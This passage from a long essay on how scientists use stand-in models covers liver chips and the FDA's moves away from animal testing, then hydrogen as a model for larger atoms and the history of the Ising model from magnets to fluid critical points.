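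The comparison with spheroids is also biased because the team had picked eight drugs on which spheroids perform poorly. The comparison with animals is biased too, because all the toxic drugs had reached patients after animal tests, and the study could not include the many that those tests had screened out. The study suggests that a chip can detect some toxic drugs that animal tests miss, which is a good reason to use it alongside them. It provides no evidence that the chip would also detect the toxic drugs that animal tests screen out.

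The paper also treats the chip's sensitivity, about 87%, as the probability that a drug it flags is toxic in people. As with tests in mice, that probability also depends on what share of the candidate drugs are toxic. If 10% of candidate drugs damage the liver and the chip clears 90% of the harmless ones, only about half of the drugs it flags would be toxic, whereas all of them would be if the chip produced no false positives.

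### Closer in kind, less complete

A liver chip made from human cells is biologically closer to a patient's liver than a rat's liver is, but the rat is a more complete system. Which difference matters more depends on where a drug's harm begins. The chip was well suited to testing fialuridine because the damage begins inside the liver cell. The drug that Ewart and colleagues left out would probably have shown the advantage of testing in a whole animal.

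The result for the antibiotic trovafloxacin is less clear. Toxicologists think the drug harms the liver partly through inflammation, and in animals it does so only if they also receive something that causes inflammation. The chip detected the drug's toxicity without any added trigger. But the chip's Kupffer cells did not release more inflammatory signals as the dose rose, so the drug may have harmed the chip's cells through a different mechanism than it uses in people. If so, the correct result is weaker evidence that the chip will be right about other drugs.

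Tests on human cells can also miss a reaction that depends on the rest of the body. Human blood cells in a dish did not react strongly to TGN1412, the antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys, until researchers fixed it to a surface, which imitated how other cells in the body present it.

Some researchers combine human cells with a whole animal. In 2014 Dan Xu, Gary Peltz and colleagues gave fialuridine to mice whose livers consisted largely of human cells, and the mice developed liver failure. Others implant human brain organoids in rodents. The rodents' blood vessels grow into the tissue and supply the oxygen it needs to survive, but *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* points out that these transplants may increase the number of animals used in research.

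### How the rules changed

American law had required animal tests before human trials since 1938, according to the campaign group Species Unite in *Ask Your Senators to Support the FDA Modernization Act 3.0*. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0 ended the requirement in December 2022. It allowed companies to submit other evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may enter trials. However, the FDA's regulations still referred to animal tests.

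In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for making animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. Tests of these drugs often use many monkeys, an average of 144 for some drugs, according to the FDA. That July the NIH said it would no longer create funding programmes exclusively for animal models.

The FDA followed with draft guidance in March 2026. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) summarises it as saying that a company should specify which decision a new method is meant to support, and show that the biology it reproduces is relevant to that decision, that the results are reliable, and that the method performs well enough for the purpose. This is similar to asking which systems a stand-in represents and in which features, except that the FDA wants the answer for one decision at a time. On the same day, the NIH announced $150 million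 for seven technology centres and a shared data hub. Delcianna Winders, a professor of animal law, told Christensen that this was less than 1% of what the agency spends on animal research each year.

On 21 September 2026 the FDA issued a direct final rule, a quick procedure for changes it expects to be uncontroversial. The rule replaces phrases such as "animal tests" in the regulations with "nonclinical tests", which include tests that use chips, computer models or animals. The FDA (2026) stresses that the rule neither prohibits animal studies nor changes how much evidence a company must provide. The public can comment until 7 December. If the FDA receives significant adverse comments, it will withdraw the rule and start the slower, standard procedure; otherwise the rule will take effect on 4 February 2027. By early October the FDA had not announced a withdrawal.

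Congress may require such a rule anyway. The Senate passed a version of the FDA Modernization Act 3.0 in December 2025, and the House passed its own in July 2026. The House bill would order the FDA to publish a final rule on nonclinical testing, but the two chambers still have to agree on a single text.

European governments have concentrated on specific tests. In 2023 the European Commission promised a roadmap for phasing out animal tests of chemical safety. The British government published a strategy in November 2025 with target dates for ending or reducing tests such as those for skin and eye irritation.

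### Checking a new method

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, thinks the FDA's timetable is too optimistic. In Technology Networks' *Experts Urge Caution as FDA Moves Away From Animal Testing*, she notes that no study has shown the new methods to be at least as good as animal testing. She wants the FDA to keep requiring animal data until a method, or combination of methods, has been shown to work for a particular use. Companies could run both kinds of test in the meantime.

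Supporters reply that animal tests never had to meet this standard. dpa-AFX's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance On Alternatives To Animal Testing In Drug Development* (2026) mentions several validated methods that predicted human responses better than "unvalidated animal models". This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that an untested chip is as good as an animal, and few people would want to lower the standard for both.

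It is harder to decide what "as good as" should mean. If a chip has to agree with animal tests, its finding that fialuridine is toxic counts as an error, because the drug had appeared safe in four species. Human outcomes are a better reference in principle, because the tests are meant to predict effects in patients. But those outcomes are mostly missing for drugs that failed in animals, which is also a problem for tests of whether drugs work.

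Human outcomes can be ambiguous too. The drug companies' list used the antibiotic levofloxacin as the safer drug in a pair, but Ewart and colleagues scored it as toxic because another classification rates it as a serious concern. When it tested as non-toxic on the chip, they counted the result as a miss but suggested that it may have been correct. Liver damage from levofloxacin is reported in fewer than one in a million people.

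A reasonable compromise is to judge chips against human outcomes for some drugs and animal results for others. A chip should flag drugs known to have harmed people and clear those with a long record of safety. It should also flag most drugs dropped because of animal tests, unless there is a specific reason to think the animal results were wrong. This would take many more toxic drugs than the 15 behind Emulate's figure. Measuring a sensitivity of about 87% to within five percentage points requires roughly 170. That may be possible for the liver, since an FDA ranking lists nearly 200 drugs of greatest concern, but there are far fewer examples of rarer kinds of harm.

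People also disagree about whether a company must validate a method before using it. Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives* reports that an FDA official told reporters in March 2026 that "neither validation nor qualification is necessary". In September the FDA said that companies may use new methods if they are "adequately validated". The two statements are compatible if the first refers to a formal procedure and the second to having enough evidence for the decision at hand. Warren Casey of the NIH told a workshop that the formal procedure can take six to ten years, and that developers had spent millions on tests nobody used because the developers had not first asked what regulators would accept.

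The amount of validation a method needs should depend on what happens if it is wrong. A company that adds a chip to its animal tests may abandon a good drug because of a false alarm, but if the chip replaces the animal tests and misses a toxic drug, volunteers may be hurt. Gerke's caution is therefore most persuasive when chips replace animal tests. Ewart and colleagues proposed using their chip before the animal studies, to reject bad candidates earlier.

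Testing whether a drug works carries a different risk. In 2021 Sanofi applied to test an existing antibody against a rare nerve disease, and its only evidence that the drug would help came from a chip. The FDA allowed the trial. That was probably sensible for a rare disease with few alternatives, but the FDA's permission is not evidence that the chip's prediction was correct.

### What the new methods owe to animals

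The science writer Philip Hunter has pointed to the paradox that replacing animals requires knowledge gained from them. The organoid researcher Fides Zenk similarly says that organoids are possible only because of "the massive amount of research that came before". She is quoted in *Organoids are promising but not alternatives yet*, an article from EARA, a European group that supports animal research.

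The 2009 gut organoids depended on animal research and animal materials. Biologists had found the stem cells that carry LGR5 by marking cells in living mice and following their descendants. Two of the signalling proteins that Sato's group added were Noggin, discovered in frog embryos, and a growth factor discovered in the salivary glands of mice. The gel the organoids grew in came from a mouse tumour. Emulate's liver chips also used such a gel, along with serum from unborn calves.

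This history shows that animals were necessary for inventing the methods, but not that every new drug must be tested in animals. The paradox is more serious for organs and diseases that biologists still understand poorly. If nobody knows what the complete organ does, biologists cannot tell whether an organoid lacks something important, and learning what the organ does often requires a living animal.

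Yang and Du accept that organoids are essential but argue that yeast, worms, flies and zebrafish are unusually good for training scientists. A single student can come up with a question, breed the organisms, observe the result and test the mechanism, while work on more complex animals must often be divided among several teams. As evidence, they count 36 of 273 investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American research funder, who work on yeast, worms or flies. That is about 13%, whereas these organisms appear in only about 4% of comparable American papers.

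The gap is striking, but it compares people with papers, and the institute may favour basic research that suits these organisms. The figures also cannot show that the training made the scientists better, since able students may have chosen those laboratories. Even if Yang and Du are right, their argument supports continuing to fund fly laboratories but has little bearing on whether a company should test its next drug on a monkey or a chip.

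## The hydrogen atom as the starting point for larger atoms

Toxicologists who test a drug on a rat or a liver chip have no equation that describes both the stand-in and the patient, but physicists have had one for atoms since 1926, when Erwin Schrödinger published his equation. They could write it down for any atom, but they could solve it exactly only for atoms with a single electron. They treated hydrogen as a first approximation to larger atoms and calculated corrections, which is probably the most successful use of a stand-in in physics. However, an earlier theory had also matched hydrogen almost perfectly, and it failed on helium, which has only one more electron.

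### An exact solution for one electron

A hydrogen atom is one electron bound to a nucleus with one proton. Schrödinger's equation for a single electron and a nucleus with Z protons is

−(ħ²/2m)∇²ψ − (Ze²/r)ψ = Eψ

The wave function ψ has a value at every point in space, and its square gives the probability per unit volume of finding the electron there. The first term is the electron's energy of motion, where m is its mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The second term is the electrical attraction to the nucleus at distance r, where e is the electron's charge. E is the total energy.

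The attraction depends on the electron's distance from the nucleus but not on its direction. A physicist can therefore write ψ as a function of r multiplied by functions of two angles, which splits the equation into three simpler ones with one variable each. Solutions in which the electron stays bound to the nucleus exist only at the energies

Eₙ = −13.6 eV × Z²/n², for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a voltage of one volt. Pulling the electron out of a hydrogen atom in its lowest-energy state takes 13.6 eV.

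Physicists call each solution an orbital. An orbital is a cloud, not a path like a planet's orbit. The lowest one is round, densest at the nucleus, and fades as e^(−Zr/a), where a is 0.053 nanometres. Higher orbitals are labelled with a number n and a letter for their shape, so 2s is round and 2p has two lobes. In hydrogen, 2s and 2p have the same energy apart from tiny corrections.

In helium the electrons also repel each other, with an energy of e²/r₁₂, where r₁₂ is the distance between them. Without this term, helium's equation would be two copies of hydrogen's with nuclear charge Z = 2. But r₁₂ depends on where both electrons are, so the equation can't be split into one for each electron. Esposito and Naddeo (2012) note in *Majorana solutions to the two-electron problem* that the equation has no closed-form solution, so physicists have to approximate.

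### The right energies from the wrong theory

Niels Bohr had derived hydrogen's energies in 1913 from a different theory. He imagined the electron circling the nucleus like a planet and assumed that its angular momentum (mass × speed × radius) was a whole number n times ħ. Combined with the ordinary law of electrical attraction, this assumption allows only circles of radius n² × 0.053 nanometres, on which the electron's energy is −13.6/n² eV. An electron that drops to a smaller circle emits light at a frequency equal to the energy difference divided by Planck's constant. These frequencies matched those of the light that hydrogen emits.

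Arnold Sommerfeld then added elliptical orbits and Einstein's relativity, and derived a formula for the tiny splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines. Friedrich Paschen's measurements confirmed the formula in 1916. *Rise and premature fall of the old quantum theory* (Bucher, 2008) calls this the theory's greatest triumph. In 1928 Paul Dirac's relativistic equation for the electron gave the same energies through a very different derivation. The splitting depends partly on the electron's spin, which nobody had discovered when Sommerfeld derived his formula, so his success was partly luck. A physicist in 1916 who judged the theory by hydrogen's energies would have had good reason to trust it.

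Bohr's model of helium had two electrons at opposite ends of a diameter of the same circle. The repulsion between them cancels a quarter of a proton's pull on each, so their total energy is −2 × (2 − ¼)² × 13.6, or −83.3 eV. This was only about 5% from the measured total. But the theory had matched hydrogen far more closely, and most of helium's total comes from the attraction of the nucleus, which was the easy part. The energy needed to remove one electron was a more sensitive test. According to Gimeno and Xipell (2025), in *Blurred orbits and blurred particles*, Bohr's model gave 28.8 eV, while experiments at the time gave 25.4 ± 0.25. (The modern value is 24.6.)

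More elaborate orbits did not help. John Van Vleck got 20.7 eV from a model in which the two electrons moved on circles tilted relative to each other. In 1923 Max Born and Werner Heisenberg applied the theory to helium's excited states more generally and again got wrong energies. They concluded that either the quantum rules were wrong or electrons did not obey the laws of mechanics.

One attempt, in a 1922 letter from Heisenberg to Sommerfeld, came very near the measured energy for removing an electron by allowing half-integers where the theory required whole numbers. Esposito and Naddeo report that Heisenberg did not publish it because Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli objected, and that similar attempts failed on the excited states. When physicists can choose among many orbits and rules and have only one number to match, some combination is likely to match by chance.

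Bucher (2007), in *Coulomb oscillations as a remedy for the helium atom*, argues that helium did not refute the idea of orbits and that physicists had chosen the wrong ones. He lets the electrons swing straight through the nucleus and gets within 1% of the measured total energy. But he gets this result by averaging two rough estimates of how strongly the electrons repel each other, and he knew the answer in advance, so it is open to the same doubt as Heisenberg's.

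### Helium in numbers

Schrödinger's equation gave the same energy levels for hydrogen as Bohr's theory did, so physicists could not tell from those levels which was right, but they could from helium's energy. Removing helium's first electron takes 24.6 eV and removing the second takes 54.4 eV, so the total energy of the two is about −79.0 eV.

The simplest approximation ignores the repulsion. Each electron then has the energy of a single electron around two protons, −13.6 × 2² = −54.4 eV, and the total is −108.8 eV. This is almost 30 eV too low, because repulsion raises the energy.

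The next step keeps the same two orbitals and adds the average repulsion between the two clouds of charge. The repulsion is (5/4) × 2 × 13.6 = 34.0 eV, which raises the total to −74.8 eV. Albrecht Unsöld did this calculation in 1926. It implies that removing one electron takes 20.4 eV, which is slightly further from the true value than Van Vleck's 20.7 eV. In this crude approximation the right theory did no better than the wrong one, so these two numbers alone gave no reason to prefer the right one.

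But when physicists guess a wave function and use the full Schrödinger equation to calculate its average energy, the result can never be lower than the true lowest energy. A guess that gives a lower energy is therefore always closer to the right energy, and physicists can tell that it is an improvement without an experiment. Van Vleck had no such guide, because a more complicated orbit could move his answer in either direction.

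Georg Kellner used this principle to improve the orbitals. Each electron partly screens the nucleus from the other, so each should feel an effective charge of less than 2. In the simplest version of his idea, both electrons have the orbital e^(−kr/a), where k is the effective charge. The total energy in units of 13.6 eV is then

E(k) = 2k² − 8k + (5/4)k

The terms are the kinetic energy, the attraction to the nucleus and the average repulsion between the electrons. Setting k = 2 gives Unsöld's result. The energy is lowest where its slope is zero, at 4k = 8 − 5/4, so k = 27/16, or about 1.69. The total energy is then −77.5 eV, which is 1.5 eV too high.

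In all these wave functions, the probability of finding one electron at a given place does not depend on where the other one is. Real electrons tend to avoid each other, which physicists call electron correlation. Egil Hylleraas, a Norwegian working with Born in Göttingen, first simplified the problem by noticing that the wave function of helium's lowest state depends only on the triangle formed by the nucleus and the two electrons, so three variables are enough instead of six. In 1929 he made the distance between the electrons one of the three, so that the wave function could be larger when they were far apart.

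Using only six adjustable parameters, Hylleraas calculated that removing one electron from a helium atom takes 1.8065 units of 13.6 eV. The measured value is 1.807. Sucher (1996), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Helium Atom*, says that this agreement was important in establishing the quantitative accuracy of Schrödinger's equation for several electrons.

| Calculation | Total energy of helium (eV) | Difference from −79.0 |
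|---|---|---|
| Bohr's circular orbit | −83.3 | −4.3 |
| Schrödinger's equation, no repulsion | −108.8 | −29.8 |
| Average repulsion added | −74.8 | +4.2 |
| Effective charge of 27/16 | −77.5 | +1.5 |
| Hylleraas, 1929 | −79.0 | less than 0.1 |

*Hylleraas-Configuration Interaction calculations on the 1¹S ground state of helium atom* (2012) isolates the effect of Hylleraas's variable, the distance between the electrons. A combination of 45 products of round orbitals gives an energy of −78.34 eV, and adding 45 terms that also contain this distance gives −79.01 eV. Charles Schwartz later used 10,257 terms and printed the energy to 35 decimal places in *Experiment and theory in computations of the He atom ground state*. His result still differs from the measured value by about 0.01 eV, mostly because the calculation holds the nucleus still and leaves out relativity.

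### Building larger atoms from orbitals

Hylleraas's method quickly becomes unmanageable because every pair of electrons adds another distance. Neon, with ten electrons, has 45 pairs. At the end of 1927 Douglas Hartree had introduced a cruder method that works for much larger atoms. It begins with a guess at the orbital of each electron. For each electron in turn, the physicist works out the field of the nucleus and of the other electrons, treating each of those as a smeared-out cloud of charge. In helium, the first electron's potential energy is

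V(r₁) = −2e²/r₁ + e² ∫ |ψ₂(r₂)|²/r₁₂ dr₂

where the integral averages over all positions of the second electron. Solving the one-electron equation in this field gives a new orbital. The new orbitals produce slightly different fields, so the physicist repeats the calculation until the orbitals stop changing.

This replaces one equation in many variables with many equations like hydrogen's. If the field is also averaged over all directions, it depends only on the distance r from the nucleus, and the angular shapes of hydrogen's orbitals and their labels s, p and d carry over unchanged. But physicists have to recalculate, for each atom, how the orbitals vary with r.

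Hartree's method also treated the electrons as if someone could tell them apart. Electrons are identical, and their joint wave function has to change sign when two of them swap places. For two electrons with the same spin in orbitals a and b, it is proportional to

a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2)

If a and b are the same orbital, this is zero everywhere, so two electrons with the same spin cannot share an orbital, a case of Pauli's exclusion principle. Vladimir Fock built the sign change into Hartree's method in 1930, creating what is now called the Hartree–Fock method. Each orbital holds at most two electrons, with opposite spins, and filling the orbitals from the lowest energy upwards explains most of the periodic table.

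Nobody could have learned the exclusion principle from hydrogen, because the principle concerns how two electrons behave together and hydrogen has only one. Pauli arrived at it in 1925 from the structure of larger atoms. The next year Heisenberg used it to explain why helium has two families of energy levels, with spectral lines within each family but none between them. Gimeno and Xipell stress that Heisenberg started from hydrogen's solutions and that his main novelty was treating the electrons as indistinguishable. Going from hydrogen to helium therefore required both a new term in the equation and a new rule about which solutions can occur.

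### Where hydrogen misleads

In hydrogen, the 2s and 2p orbitals have equal energies because of the exact way the nucleus's attraction weakens with distance. Other electrons change how the attraction varies, so the two energies differ in larger atoms. In lithium, two electrons fill the lowest orbital and screen most of the nucleus's charge from the third. A 2s electron spends some time close to the nucleus, inside the screen, while a 2p electron mostly stays outside. The third electron's energy is therefore −5.4 eV in 2s but −3.5 eV in 2p, compared with −3.4 eV for both orbitals in hydrogen.

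In larger atoms these shifts change the order in which the orbitals fill. If the orbitals kept hydrogen's energies, the first three levels would hold 2, 8 and 18 electrons, so the first three unreactive elements would have 2, 10 and 28. Helium and neon do have 2 and 10, but the third, argon, has 18. The five 3d orbitals, which have the same energy as 3s and 3p in hydrogen, lie so much higher in argon that they stay empty. In potassium, the next element, the last electron goes into 4s instead of 3d.

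The other main error is the missing correlation. The best possible Hartree–Fock calculation for helium gives about −77.9 eV, still 1.1 eV too high, because each electron responds only to the average position of the other. That is an error of just 1.4%, but chemical bonds typically take only a few electronvolts to break. For a molecule of two fluorine atoms, Hartree–Fock gives a higher energy than for the separate atoms, so the molecule should fall apart, which it doesn't. (Similar averaging in models of magnets goes wrong near a phase transition.)

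Extending hydrogen's equation to two electrons can also go wrong in a less obvious way. To describe helium with relativity included, Gregory Breit took the seemingly natural step of combining Dirac's equation for each electron with the repulsion between them. Sucher recounts that some 20 years passed before Gerald Brown and David Ravenhall showed that the resulting equation has no bound states. Dirac's equation also has solutions with negative energy, so one electron can drop into one of these states while the other takes the released energy and escapes. Sucher thinks the flaw went unnoticed largely because Breit's approximations reproduced the correction terms physicists expected, and experiments were not precise enough to expose it. Physicists later repaired the theory by excluding the negative-energy states.

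### Why the stand-in worked

Hydrogen's main advantage over a mouse or a fly as a model is that physicists know what it leaves out. The same equation applies to hydrogen and to larger atoms, and the largest missing term is the repulsion between electrons, which follows the same electrical law as the attraction to the nucleus. Biologists have no equation that specifies how a mouse differs from a human patient. Physicists can also calculate how much each correction changes the energy and, for the lowest state, tell whether a new wave function is better without comparing it with an experiment.

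Physicists needed the test on helium to justify extending quantum mechanics from hydrogen to larger atoms. Bohr's theory had also seemed to apply to every atom, and it had worked just as well for hydrogen. But it failed for helium, where quantum mechanics succeeded. Helium was a good test because it is simple enough to calculate accurately but has two electrons that repel each other. The extrapolator's circle, the problem that checking whether a model represents its target requires already knowing about the target, was not a serious obstacle because physicists could measure helium as easily as hydrogen. They still needed the theory to predict the properties of the many atoms and molecules they had not yet measured, and to explain the ones they had.

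Some corrections take too much computation to calculate, even though the equation is known. The wave function of an atom with N electrons depends on 3N coordinates, so accurate calculations become much harder as N increases. For large atoms and molecules, chemists often have to choose approximations partly by how well those approximations have worked on similar cases, which is closer to how biologists use model organisms.

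*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites hydrogen as a source of intuition for much broader classes of system. Hydrogen did provide that intuition, but physicists relying on it alone would have expected argon not to be a noble gas. Hydrogen was a reliable guide to larger atoms because physicists could calculate the corrections. A neural network simple enough to solve exactly would need similarly calculable corrections to be as useful a guide to a large one.

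### Hydrogen as a precision test

Physicists now measure hydrogen mainly to test the theory, since they can calculate some of its energies to up to 13 digits. The calculation starts from Dirac's equation and adds corrections from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, and a small correction because the proton is not a point. For spherical orbitals, this last correction is proportional to r²/n³, where r is the proton's radius.

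In 2010 a measurement of the proton's radius cast doubt on this agreement. Researchers had replaced hydrogen's electron with a muon, a particle about 200 times heavier that stays much closer to the proton, which makes it far more sensitive to the proton's size. They measured a radius of about 0.84 femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), but the accepted value was about 0.88. One possible explanation was that the theory was missing a term. Later measurements on ordinary hydrogen disagreed with one another, and none was precise enough to settle the matter.

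Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen*, measured the frequency of light that lifts the electron from 2s to 6p. They sent a beam of cold hydrogen atoms across two laser beams travelling in opposite directions, so that the frequency shifts caused by the atoms' motion cancelled. They measured 730,690,248,610.79 kilohertz, with an uncertainty of 0.48, and the predicted frequency was the same, with an uncertainty of 0.23. Given these uncertainties, agreement to the last digit is luck, but the comparison tests the theory to 0.7 parts per trillion. The measurement also implies a proton radius of 0.8406 femtometres, in line with the muon result.

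The test is not fully independent, because the prediction requires values for the proton's radius and the Rydberg constant, which sets the overall scale of the energies. *Precision spectroscopy of the 2S-nP transitions in atomic hydrogen* (2025) points out that both values come largely from measurements of hydrogen itself. With only one or two measured frequencies, a physicist could adjust these constants to fit and so hide an error in the theory. Maisenbacher and colleagues therefore took the radius from the muon experiments and the Rydberg constant from a different hydrogen frequency, so they had nothing left to adjust when they predicted the frequency they measured. In April 2026, *Precision Spectroscopy of 2S-nS Transitions in Atomic Hydrogen* (2026) reported another value for the radius, based on a different set of frequencies.

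## The Ising model: from a model of magnets to a description of fluids

Hydrogen was a good model for larger atoms because physicists could calculate the effects it left out. The Ising model leaves out nearly everything about a magnet, and nobody has a list of corrections that would make it an accurate model of iron. For about thirty years, most physicists thought it had little to do with real materials. In the early 1960s, they found that it described xenon and argon surprisingly well near the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which a fluid's liquid and gas phases become indistinguishable, even though the atoms of these fluids are not magnets and do not sit on a lattice.

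### The model

A piece of iron loses its permanent magnetism when heated above about 770 °C. In 1907 Pierre Weiss explained this by supposing that a field proportional to the magnetisation of the whole piece acts on each atomic magnet. Wilhelm Lenz suggested in 1920 that an atomic magnet in a crystal can point in only two opposite directions, and that its neighbours affect which way it points. In 1922 he gave the problem to his student Ernst Ising. In *Contribution to the Theory of Ferromagnetism* (1925), Ising argued that the forces between atoms fade quickly with distance, so he let only neighbouring magnets interact.

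Each point i of the lattice has a spin σᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. The energy of an arrangement of spins is

E = −J Σ σᵢσⱼ − h Σ σᵢ

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and h is the strength of an external magnetic field. If J is positive, two aligned neighbours contribute −J and two opposed neighbours contribute +J, so the energy favours alignment. In *Origins of the Ising model* (2025), de Oliveira points out that the model also needs a rule for how likely each arrangement is. At temperature T the probability is

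P = e^(−E/kT) / Z

where k is Boltzmann's constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Arrangements with low energy dominate when it is cold. When it is hot, disordered arrangements dominate because there are so many more of them. The magnetisation m is the average spin, and a permanent magnet is one in which m stays above zero after the field is switched off.

### Ising's chain and his mistake

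Ising solved the model for a single line of spins. In the notation above, his result is

m = sinh(h/kT) / √(sinh²(h/kT) + e^(−4J/kT))

When h goes to zero, so does m, at any temperature above absolute zero. A chain therefore cannot be a permanent magnet.

A simpler argument shows why. Start with N spins all pointing up and flip every spin to the right of some point. Only one pair of neighbours now disagrees, so this boundary, called a domain wall, costs 2J however many spins have flipped. But the wall can sit in any of N − 1 places. At a fixed temperature, a system minimises its free energy, which is the energy minus kT times the logarithm of the number of available arrangements. Adding a wall changes the free energy by

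2J − kT ln(N − 1)

In a long enough chain, this change in free energy is negative at any temperature above zero, so walls form, though they may be far apart. If kT is a fifth of J, the average distance between walls is about 22,000 spins. Almost every spin then points the same way as its neighbours, but the long stretches of up and down cancel out.

Ising then tried to extend the result to three dimensions by imagining a crystal made of n₁ parallel chains, bound so strongly that neighbouring chains always flip together. Each layer across the crystal then acts like one large spin, and the crystal becomes a chain of layers in which a boundary between opposite spins takes n₁ times as much energy as in a single chain. The magnetisation still fell to zero when the field was removed. Since he thought strong binding should favour magnetism, he concluded that no three-dimensional version would be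 magnetic either.

Ising's mistake was to keep the number of chains fixed while making them indefinitely long, so he had solved the model for a thick chain rather than a three-dimensional crystal. In a cube with L spins along each edge, a flat wall between opposite spins adds energy 2JL², but its roughly L possible positions lower the free energy by only about kT ln L. As the cube grows, the added energy increases much faster than this reduction. Ising's formula gives a permanent magnet if the crystal becomes infinitely wide before the field is switched off.

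Ising had been a little more careful in his thesis. According to *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017), which his son Thomas co-wrote, he allowed there that a three-dimensional lattice might be stable enough to stay magnetised, but could not do the calculation. He still expected that it would not. Karl Herzfeld remarked in 1925 that Ising's claim about three dimensions needed a proof, and in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli thought it very likely that a three-dimensional lattice would be magnetic.

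### Order in two dimensions

Rudolf Peierls heard a mathematician argue in a lecture that the model could not be magnetic in two or three dimensions. He was irritated enough to look for a proof of the opposite, which he published in 1936. Suppose that all the spins at the edge of a square lattice point up. Draw a short line between every pair of neighbours that disagree. The lines form closed loops around islands of down spins, and a loop of length ℓ costs 2Jℓ. At each corner a loop can continue in at most three directions, so the number of loops of length ℓ around a given spin is at most about ℓ × 3^ℓ. The chance that such a loop surrounds the spin is therefore at most about

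ℓ × 3^ℓ × e^(−2Jℓ/kT)

At a low enough temperature, the last factor shrinks much faster than the others grow. Even the sum over all lengths is then small, so most spins point the same way as those at the edge, however far away the edge is. This doesn't hold for a chain, because a wall there adds the same energy however many spins it flips. Peierls's proof had a gap, which Robert Griffiths fixed in 1964. A similar argument works in three dimensions.

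In 1941 Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier located the transition on the square lattice at kT_c = 2J/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.27J. Lars Onsager calculated the free energy exactly in 1944, for zero field, and found that the specific heat (the heat needed to warm the system by one degree) becomes infinite at this temperature. He announced a formula for the magnetisation in 1948 without publishing a derivation. Chen-Ning Yang published one in 1952. Just below the transition it gives

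m ∝ (T_c − T)^β, with β = 1/8

The power β is a critical exponent. The transition is continuous because the magnetisation falls smoothly to zero instead of jumping. When β is small, the magnetisation stays high until the temperature is close to T_c, then falls steeply. If the temperature moves ten times closer to T_c, the magnetisation falls by about 25% when β is 1/8. In the three-dimensional model, which nobody has solved exactly, β is about 0.326 and the same change reduces the magnetisation by about 53%.

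### Why physicists dismissed it

By then most physicists no longer thought of the Ising model as a description of magnets. In 1928 Werner Heisenberg had traced ferromagnetism to a quantum effect between the electrons of neighbouring atoms. In his model, an electron's spin can point in any direction, so the Ising model's restriction to two directions seemed wrong for most magnets.

In *Phenomena, Models and Understanding* (2005), Niss reviewed papers from the late 1940s and 1950s that cited Ising or Onsager, and found that most dealt with mathematical technicalities. Onsager valued the model mainly as a proof that statistical mechanics could produce a phase transition at all. Albantakis calls this kind of model "embedded" because it works out the consequences of an established theory, whereas Volterra's fish equations belong to no such theory. A physicist could therefore learn something about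 statistical mechanics from the Ising model without believing that any material resembled it. The one phenomenon that the two-dimensional model might have described was gases sticking to surfaces, but nobody compared the existing measurements of it with Onsager's result.

Alloys were an exception, because each site in a crystal of two metals holds one of two kinds of atom, which +1 and −1 can represent directly. Cyril Domb's group in London also kept working on the model for magnets, even though physicists who studied magnetism told him it had "little physical reality". He chose it because the Heisenberg model was far harder to analyse near the transition.

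Domb's group expanded quantities such as the magnetisation in long power series and estimated the critical exponents from the terms they could calculate. A finite number of terms is not enough to prove what happens at the transition, but the method gave good answers in two dimensions, where the group could check it against the exact solution, so Domb trusted it in three dimensions too.

### From magnets to gases

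In 1952 Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee showed that the model could also describe a gas, a correspondence that *Fifty Years of the Exact Solution of the Two-Dimensional Ising Model* also mentions. Suppose that each site holds at most one molecule, and that two molecules on neighbouring sites attract each other with energy ε. Let nᵢ be 1 if site i is occupied and 0 if it is empty. Substituting nᵢ = (1 + σᵢ)/2 gives

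−ε Σ nᵢnⱼ = −(ε/4) Σ σᵢσⱼ + terms that act like a magnetic field + a constant

This is the Ising energy with J = ε/4. Up spins are molecules and down spins are gaps, so magnetisation corresponds to density and the external field corresponds roughly to pressure. Below T_c, a magnet with no external field can have mostly up spins or mostly down spins, just as a fluid at its boiling point can be a dense liquid or a thin gas. As the temperature and pressure rise along the boiling curve, the two densities get closer until they meet at the critical point, and β describes how fast the difference disappears.

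Part of the idea dates from 1936, when Peierls noticed that Ralph Fowler's model of gas sticking to a surface was equivalent to Ising's. The correspondence was no reason to think that real gases behave like the Ising model, because their molecules move freely instead of sitting on a lattice.

That evidence came from experiments. In 1962 Alexander Voronel' and colleagues in Moscow reported that the specific heat of argon seemed to become infinite at its critical point. Two years later Michael Fisher, a colleague of Domb's, compared the three-dimensional model with their data and older measurements of xenon. The table includes these comparisons and one for the pressure, along with modern calculations.

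| Exponent | What it describes | Fluids, measured by 1964 | Model, calculated by 1964 | Model, current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | Difference between liquid and gas density | 0.345 ± 0.015 (xenon) | 0.303–0.318 | 0.326 |
| γ | Growth of compressibility | above 1.1 (xenon) | 1.25 | 1.237 |
| δ | Pressure against density at T_c | 4.2 (three fluids) | 5.2 ± 0.15 | 4.79 |
| α | Growth of specific heat above T_c | positive, below 0.1 (argon) | 0.2 | 0.110 |

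The match was far from perfect, and the values of δ clearly differed. The match impressed physicists partly because the usual alternative, mean-field theory, gives β = 1/2, which is much further from the measurements. Niss argues that the results on argon and oxygen were the main reason physicists began to take the model seriously, and that this improved its reputation as a model of magnets too.

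The gap in β came from small errors in both figures, though Fisher thought it was real and blamed the unrealistic lattice. Better calculations later raised the model's value to 0.326, and measurements closer to the critical point lowered the fluids' value to about the same number. If physicists had demanded exact agreement in 1964, they would have rejected the model because of these errors.

### Why the details drop out

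Domb's group had noticed that the exponents depend strongly on the number of dimensions but hardly at all on whether the lattice is made of squares or triangles. Leo Kadanoff suggested a reason in 1966, and in 1971 Kenneth Wilson developed Kadanoff's idea into a method of calculation called the renormalization group.

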